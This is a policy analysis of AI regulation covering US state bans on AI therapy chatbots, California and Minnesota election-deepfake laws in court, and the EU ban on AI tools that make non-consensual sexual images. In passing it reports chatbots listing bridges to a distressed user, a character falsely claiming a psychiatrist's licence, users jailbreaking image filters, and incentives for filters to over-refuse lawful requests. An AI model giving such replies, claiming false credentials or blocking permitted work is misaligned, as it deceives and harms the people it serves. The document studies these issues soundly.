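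The regulator relies on complaints to find violations, and it does not appear to have announced any fine or order under the Act. The risk of a penalty was enough to make Ash leave Illinois, but without a ruling, nobody knows whether Earkick's new label is enough to comply with the Act.

General chatbots are an obvious alternative for people who lose access to an app. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) cites a survey in which 28% of respondents used a chatbot for health and 60% of those used AI as "a personal therapist", or about 17% of all respondents. In another survey, about 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from generative AI. Neither figure compares use in Illinois before and after the ban, so neither shows how many people switched to general chatbots because of it.

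Whether banning a therapy app reduces dangerous replies depends on how many of its users switch to a general chatbot. For illustration, suppose the app gives a dangerous reply to 2 in 1,000 users and the chatbot to 5 in 1,000. The ban then reduces the number of dangerous replies only if fewer than 40% of the app's users switch. If the chatbot is safer than the app, the ban reduces the number even if everyone switches. This calculation leaves out the people the app would have helped.

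### Evidence on whether therapy chatbots work

The best evidence against a total ban is a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Shastri describes it as the first known randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment. The participants had anxiety, depression or eating disorders. After eight weeks, those who used Therabot had meaningfully milder symptoms than those who did not. The users also rated Therabot as similar to a therapist.

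In the Therabot trial, a person monitored every conversation and intervened if a reply was harmful or departed from evidence-based treatment. The trial is therefore evidence for a supervised chatbot, but it does not show that an unsupervised one is safe. It also compared Therabot with no Therabot rather than with a human therapist, which is still useful for people who cannot afford a therapist or find one with an opening. Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab led the research, wants larger studies and more caution across the field, but he objects that Illinois offers no clear way to show that an app is safe and effective.

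Other researchers have found serious failures. In an April 2025 study, Jared Moore of Stanford University and colleagues gave chatbots prompts that simulated mental health problems. In one prompt, according to the Daily Herald, a user who had just lost a job asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres, and several chatbots simply listed bridges. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that chatbots could encourage harmful behaviour when asked, including drug use by a hypothetical addict.

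These studies tested replies to invented users, so they identify dangers but don't measure how often real patients are harmed. They also tested models from early 2025 or before, which newer ones have largely replaced. Their results do not contradict the Therabot trial, since a chatbot can help most of its users and still fail the few in crisis. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bans, argues on behalf of those few, calling it a "privileged position" to offer people with serious problems a bot because there is a shortage of therapists.

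The bridge question is a poor argument for this ban, however, because any chatbot can fail it and Illinois bans only those offered as therapy.

### How other states worded their rules

Nevada's law, which took effect a month before the Illinois Act, has two prohibitions. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app maker, reports that an AI provider may not state or imply that its system is a therapist, counsellor or doctor, and may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to provide certain services. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the law as covering services "that would constitute the practice of professional mental or behavioral health care" if a human provided them.

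This wording improves on the Illinois definition. It probably doesn't cover stress-relief exercises that a person could teach without a licence. It also makes relabelling less useful, because a "chatbot for self care" is still unlawful if its maker programmed it to do a therapist's job. But "specifically programmed" excludes general chatbots, whatever people use them for. The law also bars school staff from feeding a student's words to an AI system to ask whether the student is in crisis (Lopopolo, 2026, *U.S. states are all over the map*).

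Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI before the first conversation, when a user returns after a week away, and whenever a user asks. Suppliers may not sell a user's health information or use the user's messages to target advertisements. Unlike Illinois, Utah also gives suppliers that file a thorough safety policy with the state a safe harbour against claims that they practised therapy without a licence.

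More states acted in 2026. Moen finds that in June Rhode Island copied the Illinois structure almost word for word and Vermont passed its own version. Tennessee's much narrower law bans only advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) adds Colorado and Maine. It also counts Tennessee, although an app there can offer the worry exercise as long as nobody presents it as a professional.

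| State | What the rule depends on | App sold as AI therapy | Wellness app | General chatbot | Maximum per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The purpose of the service and who conducts it | Unlawful | Probably lawful as self-help | Probably lawful | $10,000 |
| Nevada | What the system claims to be and what its maker programmed it to do | Unlawful | Lawful unless it provides professional care | Lawful unless presented as a therapist | $15,000 |
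| Tennessee | What the provider claims | Lawful unless presented as a qualified professional | Lawful on the same terms | Lawful on the same terms | $5,000 |
| Utah | Whether users would reasonably take it for therapy | Lawful under conditions | Outside the rules if scripted | Probably outside the rules | $2,500, or $5,000 in court |

California nearly joined the states with bans. An early version of the state's bill would have prohibited offering psychotherapy by any means except as the law allowed, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The final version applied only to therapy provided by a companion chatbot, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk*, so it would not have covered the yoga teacher. LegiScan's *CA SB903* records that the state Senate passed the bill 40–0 but the governor vetoed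 it on 30 September 2026.

New York instead requires AI companions to detect signs that a user may self-harm and direct the user to a crisis hotline, under a law in force since November 2025. This comes much closer to addressing the failure in the bridge test, and it applies whether or not anyone calls the product therapy. However, the law does not cover general chatbots that do not count as companions.

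### False credentials and tested products

Pennsylvania used older law in May 2026 to sue Character.AI, a platform for conversations with AI characters, for practising medicine without a licence. A state investigator had posed as a patient and met "Emilie", a character that claimed to be a psychiatrist, gave an invalid licence number and offered to assess whether medication might help. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on a statute that does not require the state to show that anyone was injured. White (2026) found in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* that bots on five other sites also supplied false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted.

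If that suit or a similar one succeeds, much of what the new bans add will be coverage of products openly presented as AI, as Ash was. Those products may deserve regulation, but the usual reason for a red line is that the harm is inherent in a product's purpose, and Therabot's results make that hard to argue here.

A flat ban suits false claims of credentials better than it suits AI therapy. Outside obvious fiction, a chatbot has hardly any legitimate reason to tell a person seeking help that it holds a medical licence, so the ban would block little legitimate use. Illinois could combine this ban with New York's duty to respond to crises, extend that duty to general chatbots, and permit AI therapy that has passed independent trials and has qualified people monitoring it.

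The objection to having a state licensing department judge clinical trials is that it is poorly equipped to do so, and companies would press it to accept weak trials. The state could instead defer to the Food and Drug Administration, which scheduled an expert meeting on generative AI mental health devices for November 2025. The Act currently has no exception for products the agency has authorised.

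## California's bans on election deepfakes

On 17 September 2024 California enacted two laws against election deepfakes. AB 2839 applied to people who distribute them, and AB 2655 to the online platforms that host them. Both had to satisfy the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech, including much that is false. A federal judge blocked AB 2839 after 15 days.

### What the two laws covered

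The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) banned the distribution of election messages containing "materially deceptive content". This meant audio or visual media that someone had intentionally created or altered by digital means so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Small edits, such as brightening a picture, did not count.

A fake of a candidate was unlawful only if it was "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate", and a fake of an election official or a voting machine only if it was reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the outcome. The ban applied for 120 days before any election in California, and it continued for 60 days after the election for fakes of election officials and voting equipment. In a year with two statewide elections more than four months apart, it applied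 for at least 240 days.

The law applied only to distributors who acted knowingly and with "malice", which it defined as knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. This protected people who honestly mistook a fake for a real recording, but not satirists, who know that their fakes are false. Requiring intent to deceive would have protected satirists too.

Candidates, campaign committees, election officials and anyone who saw or heard the content could sue for damages or for an order to stop its distribution. Satire was exempt only if it carried the words "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", or the equivalent for images and audio. In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text.

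The California Legislature's *AB 2655* (2024) required large platforms to label some deceptive election content and to let Californians report it. Platforms also had to remove some of this content, according to the *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), which the conservative legal organisation Alliance Defending Freedom wrote for the law's challengers. Candidates, the state's Attorney General and local government lawyers, among others, could ask a court to make a platform comply.

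### The Harris parody

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. In it, an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying so. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video.

Kohls sued minutes after Newsom signed the two laws, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. They allege that the legislature, in coordination with Newsom's office, had replaced a full exemption for satire with the labelling rule. Judge John Mendez issued a preliminary injunction against AB 2839 on 2 October 2024. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and the platforms X and Rumble were among those who later brought challenges. Mendez issued his final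 rulings on both laws in August 2025.

### Why AB 2839 failed

In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that AB 2839 restricted speech based on content, because it applied only to certain topics, such as candidates and voting equipment. The court also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned fakes that made a candidate look bad but not those that made her look good. Finally, it found that the law favoured some speakers, since candidates could post labelled fakes of themselves and broadcasters had separate exemptions.

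A law that restricts political speech based on its content must pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. California compared AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment has long allowed. But fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie, and only a person harmed by a defamatory statement can sue over it. AB 2839 required only that harm be likely, and it let people sue even if they hadn't been harmed.

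The court accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. It cited robocalls in an imitation of President Biden's voice that urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. The law failed because the state had less restrictive means available:

- enforcing existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright
- banning only falsehoods that cause a recognised legal harm, such as voter intimidation
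- banning only provably false statements about matters such as the time, place or manner of voting
- letting only candidates whom the falsehood has actually harmed sue
- relying on fact-checkers, user-written notes on social media and public education.

Some of these would achieve much less than AB 2839. A defamation suit may bring a candidate money long after she has lost the election, and a ban on lies about voting procedures does not cover a fake video of a bribe. But California had to prove that the alternatives would not work, and the court found that it had offered no substantial evidence of this. The challengers did not have to prove that the alternatives would work equally well.

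### Why the label did not protect satire

California argued that the law did not cover Kohls's videos because parody does not pretend to be authentic. The court disagreed, since ordinary people had mistaken the videos for real recordings and the state had earlier said that a voter could have believed the Harris one. The law's exemption for labeled satire also weakened the state's argument, because satire would not need an exemption if the definition never covered it.

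The court treated the label as compelled speech because it made satirists add the government's words to their work. The size rule made this worse, since a mock advertisement with a slogan across half the screen would have needed an eleven-word sentence in letters just as big. The court wrote that a mandatory label "would kill the joke". Striking out only the size rule would not have helped, because with the ban itself struck down, the law would have required labels from satirists but not from people who meant to deceive.

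A label inside the video can still be justified because it survives copying, whereas Kohls's own label did not help people who saw only Musk's post. But a small line of text in a corner would also survive copying.

### Platform immunity and AB 2655

AB 2655, by contrast, failed because the court held that it was overridden by Section 230, a federal law that prevents states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. AB 2655 let courts act against platforms that failed to remove or label other people's posts. Judge Mendez (2025), in *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, barred the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble and expressly left their free-speech claims undecided. California then agreed not to enforce it against any other online service that Section 230 covers.

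Congress could remove the Section 230 obstacle by amending the statute, but it cannot change the First Amendment by ordinary legislation. Section 230 immunity also protects only platforms, so Kohls could not have relied on it for a video he made himself. AB 2839 already exempted platforms from liability. Without AB 2655, however, platforms have no duty to act on a fake, which leaves California little recourse when the uploader is anonymous and abroad.

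California appealed in September 2025. In a March 2026 brief, the challengers asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to uphold the ruling on Section 230 and argued that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment. The appeal does not concern AB 2839, and the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

### Two tests for a draft

American courts call a speech law overbroad if it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may lawfully restrict. Overbreadth is therefore one kind of over-inclusion. San Francisco's accidental ban on phones with Face ID was over-inclusive but not overbroad in this sense, because buying a phone is not speech.

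Under the method the Supreme Court set out in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a court works out what the law covers, decides which of those applications violate the First Amendment, and compares them with the rest. A drafter can do the same before a vote with a list of realistic cases. For AB 2839, the list would include a forged confession, a mock advertisement, and an activist's video of the mayor singing about potholes. Jokes are probably much more common than forgeries, so the comparison would have gone against the law. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California concluded that the law's unconstitutional applications would regularly outweigh its constitutional ones. It also held that a law discriminating by viewpoint fails without any such comparison, so a drafter should check for viewpoint discrimination first.

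The other test is vagueness. A law is unconstitutionally vague if it does not clearly define what it prohibits. Courts are stricter about this when the law affects speech, because a vague law chills speech and lets officials choose their targets. In the court's example, an AI video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and put off everyone else, so nobody can say in advance whether it harms her prospects.

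When the judge asked California's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position. Drafters could check a ban's clarity by showing the draft and a few real videos to the officials who would enforce it. If those officials can't tell which videos are unlawful, a satirist can't either. The ban should depend on facts that a speaker can find out, such as the date of an election, rather than on how voters will react.

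### What the courts decided about Minnesota's law

Minnesota made distributing election deepfakes a crime in 2023. Its law covers a fake "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it, if someone distributes it without the depicted person's consent, within 90 days before an election, and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. In 2024, the legislature extended the ban to further periods and made convicted state and local candidates forfeit their nomination or office.

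Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's post of the Harris video. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) explained for the federal appeals court why neither obtained an injunction. Kohls lacked standing because a video labelled as parody does not meet the definition of a deepfake, so he had not shown that the law threatened him. Franson had standing because she had shared the video without a label, but she had voted for the law and then waited more than sixteen months to ask for an injunction.

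X brought a separate suit. According to FindLaw, a judge ruled in December 2025 that X lacked standing to bring its Section 230 challenge. X amended its complaint, and Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that Minnesota has asked the court to dismiss the new version too.

| Court | Decision | Ruling on free speech? |
|---|---|---|
| California district court, October 2024 | Blocked AB 2839 temporarily | Yes: probably unconstitutional |
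| California district court, 20 August 2025 | Blocked AB 2655 for X and Rumble | No: Section 230 decided the case |
| California district court, 29 August 2025 | Blocked AB 2839 for Kohls and two other plaintiffs | Yes: unconstitutional |
| Minnesota district court, January 2025 | Refused to block the state's law temporarily | No: Kohls lacked standing and Franson had delayed |
| Minnesota district court, December 2025 | Rejected X's Section 230 challenge | No: X lacked standing |
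| Eighth Circuit, February 2026 | Upheld the refusal of January 2025 | No: the same reasons |

None of these courts has held that Minnesota's law is constitutional. Courts elsewhere have mostly sided with the speakers, as in the Hawaii ruling. In September 2026, a federal judge also ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's new deepfake law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

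The California and Minnesota courts also disagreed about the same video, though both laws depend on what a reasonable person would believe. The Eighth Circuit held that Kohls's own label took the video outside Minnesota's definition, while the California court held that AB 2839 covered the video because it lacked the state's prescribed label. Minnesota's approach is better for satirists, who can choose their own words, but worse for people who share their work. Franson, for example, could face prosecution for reposting a video that was lawful when Kohls posted it.

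### When a correction comes too late

The states' best argument is that a correction may reach voters too late. The usual American remedy for a political lie is more speech, but that doesn't help once people have voted, and a state cannot easily rerun an election. California's expert told the court that political deepfakes stick in the memory and spread too fast for governments to counteract.

As an invented example, suppose a deepfake changes 10,000 people's votes, and half of those who see a correction change back. If the deepfake appears a month before the election and 80% of these voters see the correction, 4,000 change back. If it appears on the last weekend and 20% see the correction, only 1,000 do.

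This supports a ban for the last few weeks before a vote, but not one that lasts 120 days. A lawsuit can also come too late, which weakens the ban. AB 2839 gave these cases priority in court, but a judge who receives a complaint on Sunday may not decide it by Tuesday. A ban on last-minute fakes therefore has to work mainly by deterrence, which does little against people nobody can identify.

The court relied partly on evidence that user-written notes and AI fact-checking already operate on a large scale, but that evidence does not show that they reach voters in time. Minnesota submitted two expert declarations on why counter-speech would not be enough, and the judge threw one out because it cited articles that ChatGPT had invented, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

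### California's amendment and a narrower clause

In September 2026, California rewrote AB 2839 through a new law, AB 502, in time for the November election. The final votes were 61–17 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA AB502*, 2026). The law bans deceptive content that is "material" to voters' decisions or to public confidence in an election, so it covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones (bill text, CalMatters, 2026). The ban on fakes of a candidate now applies only in the 30 days before an election in which that candidate is running.

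People who only see a fake can no longer sue. The person depicted can, as can any candidate or committee taking part in the election, although the court had suggested limiting suits to candidates who had actually been harmed. Satire is exempt without a label if a reasonable person would recognize it as satire. Otherwise it is exempt only with a label, which in a video must be at least 4% of the picture's height or width, whichever is less (about 43 pixels on a standard high-definition screen).

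AB 502 deals with the viewpoint problem and much of the labelling problem, but it still singles out election speech and treats candidates and broadcasters differently from other speakers. Satirists must still predict how others will react. In the Minnesota case there was evidence that a sitting governor and a US senator had found the Harris video realistic, so Kohls could not be sure a court would exempt it. No court appears to have ruled on AB 502 yet.

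A safer clause would build on the court's own suggestion about voting procedures:

> No person may tell voters anything the person knows to be false about when, where or how to register or vote, or distribute a fabricated recording in which a real person appears to urge people not to vote, if the person intends voters to believe it and therefore fail to cast a valid vote.

Only election officials, voters who lost their vote and people imitated in a recording could sue. The clause applies to every speaker, whichever candidate benefits. It needs no satire exemption or label, because a comedian does not intend to stop anyone from voting. It also needs no time limit, since a deliberate lie about the registration deadline can keep people from voting even if it spreads two months before an election. The clause still restricts speech by topic, so it would face strict scrutiny. The part about fabricated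 recordings is more vulnerable to challenge than the part about procedures, because urging people to stay at home is not in itself a false statement of fact.

| Message | Banned by AB 2839 in 2024? | Banned since AB 502? | Banned by the narrower clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call in the governor's voice gives everyone the wrong polling place | Doubtful: it harms no particular candidate | Probably, in the last 30 days | Yes |
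| Text message gives the wrong polling place | No | No | Yes |
| Call in a candidate's voice tells her supporters to stay at home | Yes | Yes, in the last 30 days | Yes |
| Fake video shows a candidate taking a bribe | Yes | Yes, in the last 30 days | No |
| Fake video shows a candidate rescuing a child | No | Probably, in the last 30 days | No |
| Kohls's Harris video with his own label | Yes, according to the court | Only if a reasonable person would miss the joke | No |

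The legislature cited the call in the governor's voice as one reason for passing AB 2839, but the law's wording may not have covered it. The narrower clause does cover the call but leaves out the fake bribe, another of the legislature's examples and probably the fake that candidates fear most. If a video of a fake bribe appeared on the last weekend before the election, the candidate could respond publicly and sue for defamation, but she might not win the suit until after her opponent had taken office.

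A second clause could cover that case by banning the distribution of fabricated recordings of a candidate in the last 30 days before an election if the distributor intends voters to believe they are real. Only that candidate could sue. This clause would be harder to defend than the first, because a court would again ask why fact-checking and defamation law were not enough. A legislature that wants both should enact them as separate sections, so that the rule on voting procedures can survive if a court strikes down the other.

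## The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent

In late December 2025, the social network X let its users edit pictures with the chatbot Grok. Users created and shared an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls on X, according to a Tech Policy Press article excerpted by iKNOW Politics. The news site The Record reports millions of non-consensual intimate images.

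The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Its researchers sorted a random sample of 20,000 pictures and scaled up the result. A sample of that size has very little sampling error, so the estimate depends mostly on what counts as sexualised. The group counted pictures of people in underwear and swimwear, and its researchers couldn't tell from a picture whether the person in it had agreed. Three million therefore probably overstates the number of nude images made without consent. This matters because the EU responded with a ban that does not cover swimwear.

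Labeling a fake nude as AI-generated does little for the person it humiliates, because the image can harm them even if every viewer knows it is fake. Labels can reduce the harm from election deepfakes because that harm comes from deceiving voters.

### How the clause became law

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in January 2026. The AI Act was of little help because none of its existing bans covered undressing apps.

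The EU was already amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a law meant mainly to simplify it. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026), the push for a ban came from members of the European Parliament. The Council, where member states' governments negotiate, then added a clause on "the generation of non-consensual sexual and intimate content", and Parliament's members backed a similar one within days. The Council's wording leaves much unclear, including which content is intimate and whether the clause covers a general image generator that can make nudes but was not built to.

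The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added point (ba), which describes the prohibited images, to Article 5(1). It also added paragraphs (1a) and (1b), which limit who is liable and which edits count. A companion ban, point (bb), covers child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, less than a year after the Grok scandal began.

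### Which images the ban covers

Point (ba) applies to AI systems that make or alter realistic pictures, video, sound or similar material. It applies only if the material shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person taking part in sexually explicit activities, and the person has not explicitly consented. Most of the detail is in recital 12, a paragraph of the regulation's preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals cannot override its articles.

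Material is realistic if it presents someone's face, voice or body credibly, however absurd the scene. A lifelike nude of a politician standing on the moon counts, even if the body looks nothing like her own. A cartoon of her does not count, nor does a picture that gives her a physically impossible body. A caption saying that the picture was made with AI should make no difference, because the test is whether the body looks credible, not whether anyone believes the picture.

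The ban applies only to images of an identifiable person, so it doesn't cover nudes of people who don't exist. The new provisions do not define "identifiable". A student whom only people at her school would recognise surely qualifies. If EU courts adopt the meaning used in data protection law, which includes people who can be identified indirectly, someone with a distinctive tattoo could qualify even if the image doesn't show her head.

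Recital 12 lists the intimate parts: the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The ban allows partly nude pictures that show none of these, unless they show sexually explicit activity. It is therefore too narrow to stop an AI system from putting a real woman in a bikini without her consent, which was a large part of what Grok's users were doing. A ban on "sexualised" pictures would have covered these images, but it would have been much vaguer, and filters would have had to judge poses and camera angles as well as bare skin.

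Consent must be explicit, freely given, specific and informed, and it must cover the generation or manipulation itself. For example, an actress who appeared nude in a film has not agreed to an AI version of the scene, and a woman's consent to one generated picture does not extend to others.

Under paragraph (1b), altering material does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the intimate parts shown nor changes the nature of the sexual activity shown. Someone may brighten a nude photograph, add a heading or change the background, but removing a black bar falls under the ban because it exposes more. The background example is questionable, because replacing a woman's bedroom with her office in a nude photograph could humiliate her much more than the original did.

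Read literally, (1b) also exempts face swaps, one of the oldest kinds of sexual deepfake. If someone puts a colleague's face on a performer in a pornographic video, the edit exposes no more skin and doesn't change the sexual activity. A court would almost certainly avoid this result, either by treating the new video as generated rather than manipulated, or by asking how much of the colleague it exposes. The drafters could have prevented this reading by limiting (1b) to edits that don't change who appears in the material.

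### When a provider breaks the ban

Paragraph (1a) applies two tests to providers, one based on a system's intended purpose and the other on foreseeable misuse. Providers who take precautions have a defence under the second test.

Under the first test, a provider may not offer a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. For example, an app that its maker advertises for undressing classmates in photos is unlawful as soon as it goes on the market.

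Under the second test, a provider breaks the ban without any such purpose if three things are true:

- the system's design, training or features make prohibited material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome
- users can get that outcome without significant technical modification
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it, and to correct misuse that the provider sees or hears about.

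Only the first test is a red line in the strict sense. The second sets a condition, since a provider can make a general image generator lawful by adding safeguards. Under Recital 12, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. Koever explains that if a chatbot has an unlawful image function, the ban applies only to the part that generates the images, so the provider can switch that part off and keep the rest running.

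Undressing sites can respond to the first test by claiming that they are for people who have consented. But under Recital 12, systems intended for intimate images should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A checkbox isn't reliable, because the person who ticks it may not be the person in the picture. A site could instead ask the depicted person to appear on camera and confirm that she agrees to that particular image.

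The consent procedure appears only in the recital, so a site might argue that it is not binding. An authority would then have a firmer basis for acting under the second test, because a site that undresses the person in any photograph after one click makes non-consensual nudes foreseeable and reproducible, and the click does nothing to prevent them.

### When a user breaks the ban

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making prohibited material, so generating a nude image by accident is not a breach. An architect who uses an unfiltered image generator to draw kitchens does not break the ban, even if the provider should never have released the generator. Someone who tricks a well-filtered chatbot into making a fake nude image of a colleague without consent does break it, even though the provider may have complied fully.

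The purpose test is less clear about honest mistakes. Suppose a photographer makes an AI nude of a model because her agency wrongly told him that she had agreed. He intended to make the picture, but not to make it without her consent, and the text does not settle whether the ban requires both intentions.

Another possible gap is the AI Act's exemption for purely personal use, which may protect people who keep the images to themselves unless making them is a crime. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to punish people who make such images and then make them accessible to the public. A man who uses a site to make a fake nude of an adult colleague and shows it to nobody might therefore escape both laws unless his country's criminal law is stricter, although the site would still be in breach of the AI Act.

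### Nine cases

The table applies these tests to nine cases, most of them from recital 12. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

| Case | Is the provider in breach? | Is the user in breach? |
|---|---|---|
| App that its maker sells for undressing people in photographs | Yes: this is its intended purpose | Yes, if the person has not consented |
| General image generator without filters | Yes, if it readily produces such images | Only if the user sets out to make them |
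| The same generator with state-of-the-art filters | No, if the provider also corrects misuse | Yes, if the user gets round the filters to undress someone |
| Open-weight model from which a stranger has removed the safeguards | The stranger answers for the altered version, the developer for the original | Only if the user sets out to make such images |
| Virtual try-on of clothes | No, if intimate parts stay covered or the customer consents | No, on the same terms |
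| Simulation of a patient's body for medical treatment | No, if the patient consents or, exceptionally, cannot | No, on the same terms |
| Cartoon of a naked politician | No: it is not realistic | No |
| Brighter copy of an existing nude photograph | No: it exposes nothing more | No |
| Accidental nude from an innocent prompt | Only if it is reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate | No |

The ban needs separate tests for providers and users, as the two cases with the general image generator show. Under a single test, either the architect would be liable because his software lacked filters, or the provider would be liable for every customer who got around good filters.

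Small differences in design can also affect how the ban applies to a try-on tool. A shop's tool that fits coats onto customers' photographs of themselves is plainly lawful. If it also accepts photographs of strangers and requests for transparent fabric, it can do much the same as an undressing app, and its provider needs safeguards.

### How good the safeguards must be

Recital 12 suggests several safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting how people use the system, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. The law firm Paul, Weiss advises providers to prioritize training data filtering, classifiers that check inputs and outputs, and content moderation.

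Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art, account for known and foreseeable ways around them, and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Because the state of the art advances, a filter that is adequate in 2026 may no longer be adequate in 2028, even if the law hasn't changed.

The article and the recital also seem to differ in strictness. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts ones that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Suppose a filter fails once in every 1,000 attempts to undress someone. A user who tries once will almost certainly get nothing, but one who runs a script with 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Across all users, 10 million attempts would produce about 10,000 images. Neither the article nor the recital gives an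 acceptable failure rate, so it is unclear whether this filter reliably prevents the images.

This question affects the largest companies too. Koever notes that OpenAI and Google block prompts to show a person nude or in a sexual act, but that users can get around these blocks.

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission published draft guidelines on how it applies, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Anyone may comment until 8 January 2027, so providers had to choose their safeguards before the guidelines were finished. The final guidelines would help most if they described a test that providers could run before release, with a set of known tricks for bypassing safeguards, a number of attempts and a maximum failure rate. Some providers would tune their filters to pass a fixed test and neglect other tricks, but the Commission could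 reduce this problem by adding new tricks to the test as people report them.

### Whether the ban goes too far

EDRi, the network of digital-rights groups that criticised Hungary's surveillance law, and its partner organisations objected to the ban. They were concerned about overly broad ideas of intimacy, excessive filtering, liability for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) and a rushed procedure.

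The Council's phrase "intimate content" could have covered a couple kissing or a woman photographed without her headscarf. The final text largely fixes this problem. Point (ba) refers instead to intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, and recital 12 lists the parts. The list would be safer in the article, because a court could treat a recital as mere guidance.

A stronger objection is that the ban could lead to excessive filtering. Recital 14 describes the ban as closely tailored, partly because it excludes consensual images and requires only reasonable and adequate measures from providers of general systems. But a filter can't determine from a prompt and a picture whether the person consented. The easiest way for a general provider to comply is to refuse every realistic nude of a real person, including an adult performer who wants pictures of herself. She could still use a specialised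 service that verifies consent, if one exists.

The size of the fine strengthens this incentive. Suppose a generator receives a million requests for pictures of people, and 1,000 of those requests are for prohibited images.

| | Moderate filter | Strict filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests blocked | 900 (90%) | 990 (99%) | 90 |
| Lawful requests blocked | 4,995 (0.5%) | 49,950 (5%) | 44,955 |

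The strict filter refuses about 500 more lawful requests for each additional prohibited one it stops. Many people would accept this, because a refused holiday picture is a small loss and a fake nude can cause lasting harm. But the provider can choose the strict filter without weighing these harms, because a weak filter risks a very large fine, while the ban has no penalty for refusing lawful requests and doing so only annoys some customers. The guidelines could reduce this problem by treating a moderate filter as adequate when a stricter one would block far more lawful pictures and only a few more prohibited ones.

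The text covers jailbreaks more fully. When someone gets around a provider's filter, the provider is liable only if the outcome was foreseeable, reproducible and possible without significant technical modification, and its safeguards fell short of what is reasonable. Once the provider learns of a trick that works, however, it must take reasonable corrective measures. This division of responsibility is sensible, since users cannot repair the filter and the provider cannot foresee every trick. The text sets no deadline for a repair, so it is unclear how long a known trick may keep working.

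The complaint about procedure is largely justified. Parliament approved the agreed text in June 2026, less than six months after Grok's editing feature appeared, whereas the original bans in Article 5 took about three years. The EU's two data protection bodies gave their joint opinion on the Omnibus on 20 January, before the Council added its clause. A slower review might have caught the problem with face swaps in (1b).

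Delay would also have had a drawback. Koever writes that undressing apps had been spreading for years and had become so simple that children could use them. The legislature could have banned purpose-built apps at once and taken longer over general image generators, for which safeguards are much harder to define. But the first ban would then not have covered Grok, which had caused the scandal.

### Gateway sites and altered models

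Other critics think the ban covers too little. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members who were "depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography". Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

"Associated with" is a broad category. The sites were hosting manipulated images of eight members, all women, which is far fewer than 50. Many of the other results were leftover search entries for pages that may have lost their content or never had any. However, a search for known names on 200 sites will miss images elsewhere.

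The search found "gateway" sites for 22 members. Such a page shows a politician's name with her biography or portrait, and links to a tool that can turn her picture into a nude. The person who runs the page is inviting abuse of a particular woman but may not be breaking the ban, which covers placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, but not posting a link to it. If the tool's provider runs the gateway, the page is at least useful evidence of the tool's intended purpose.

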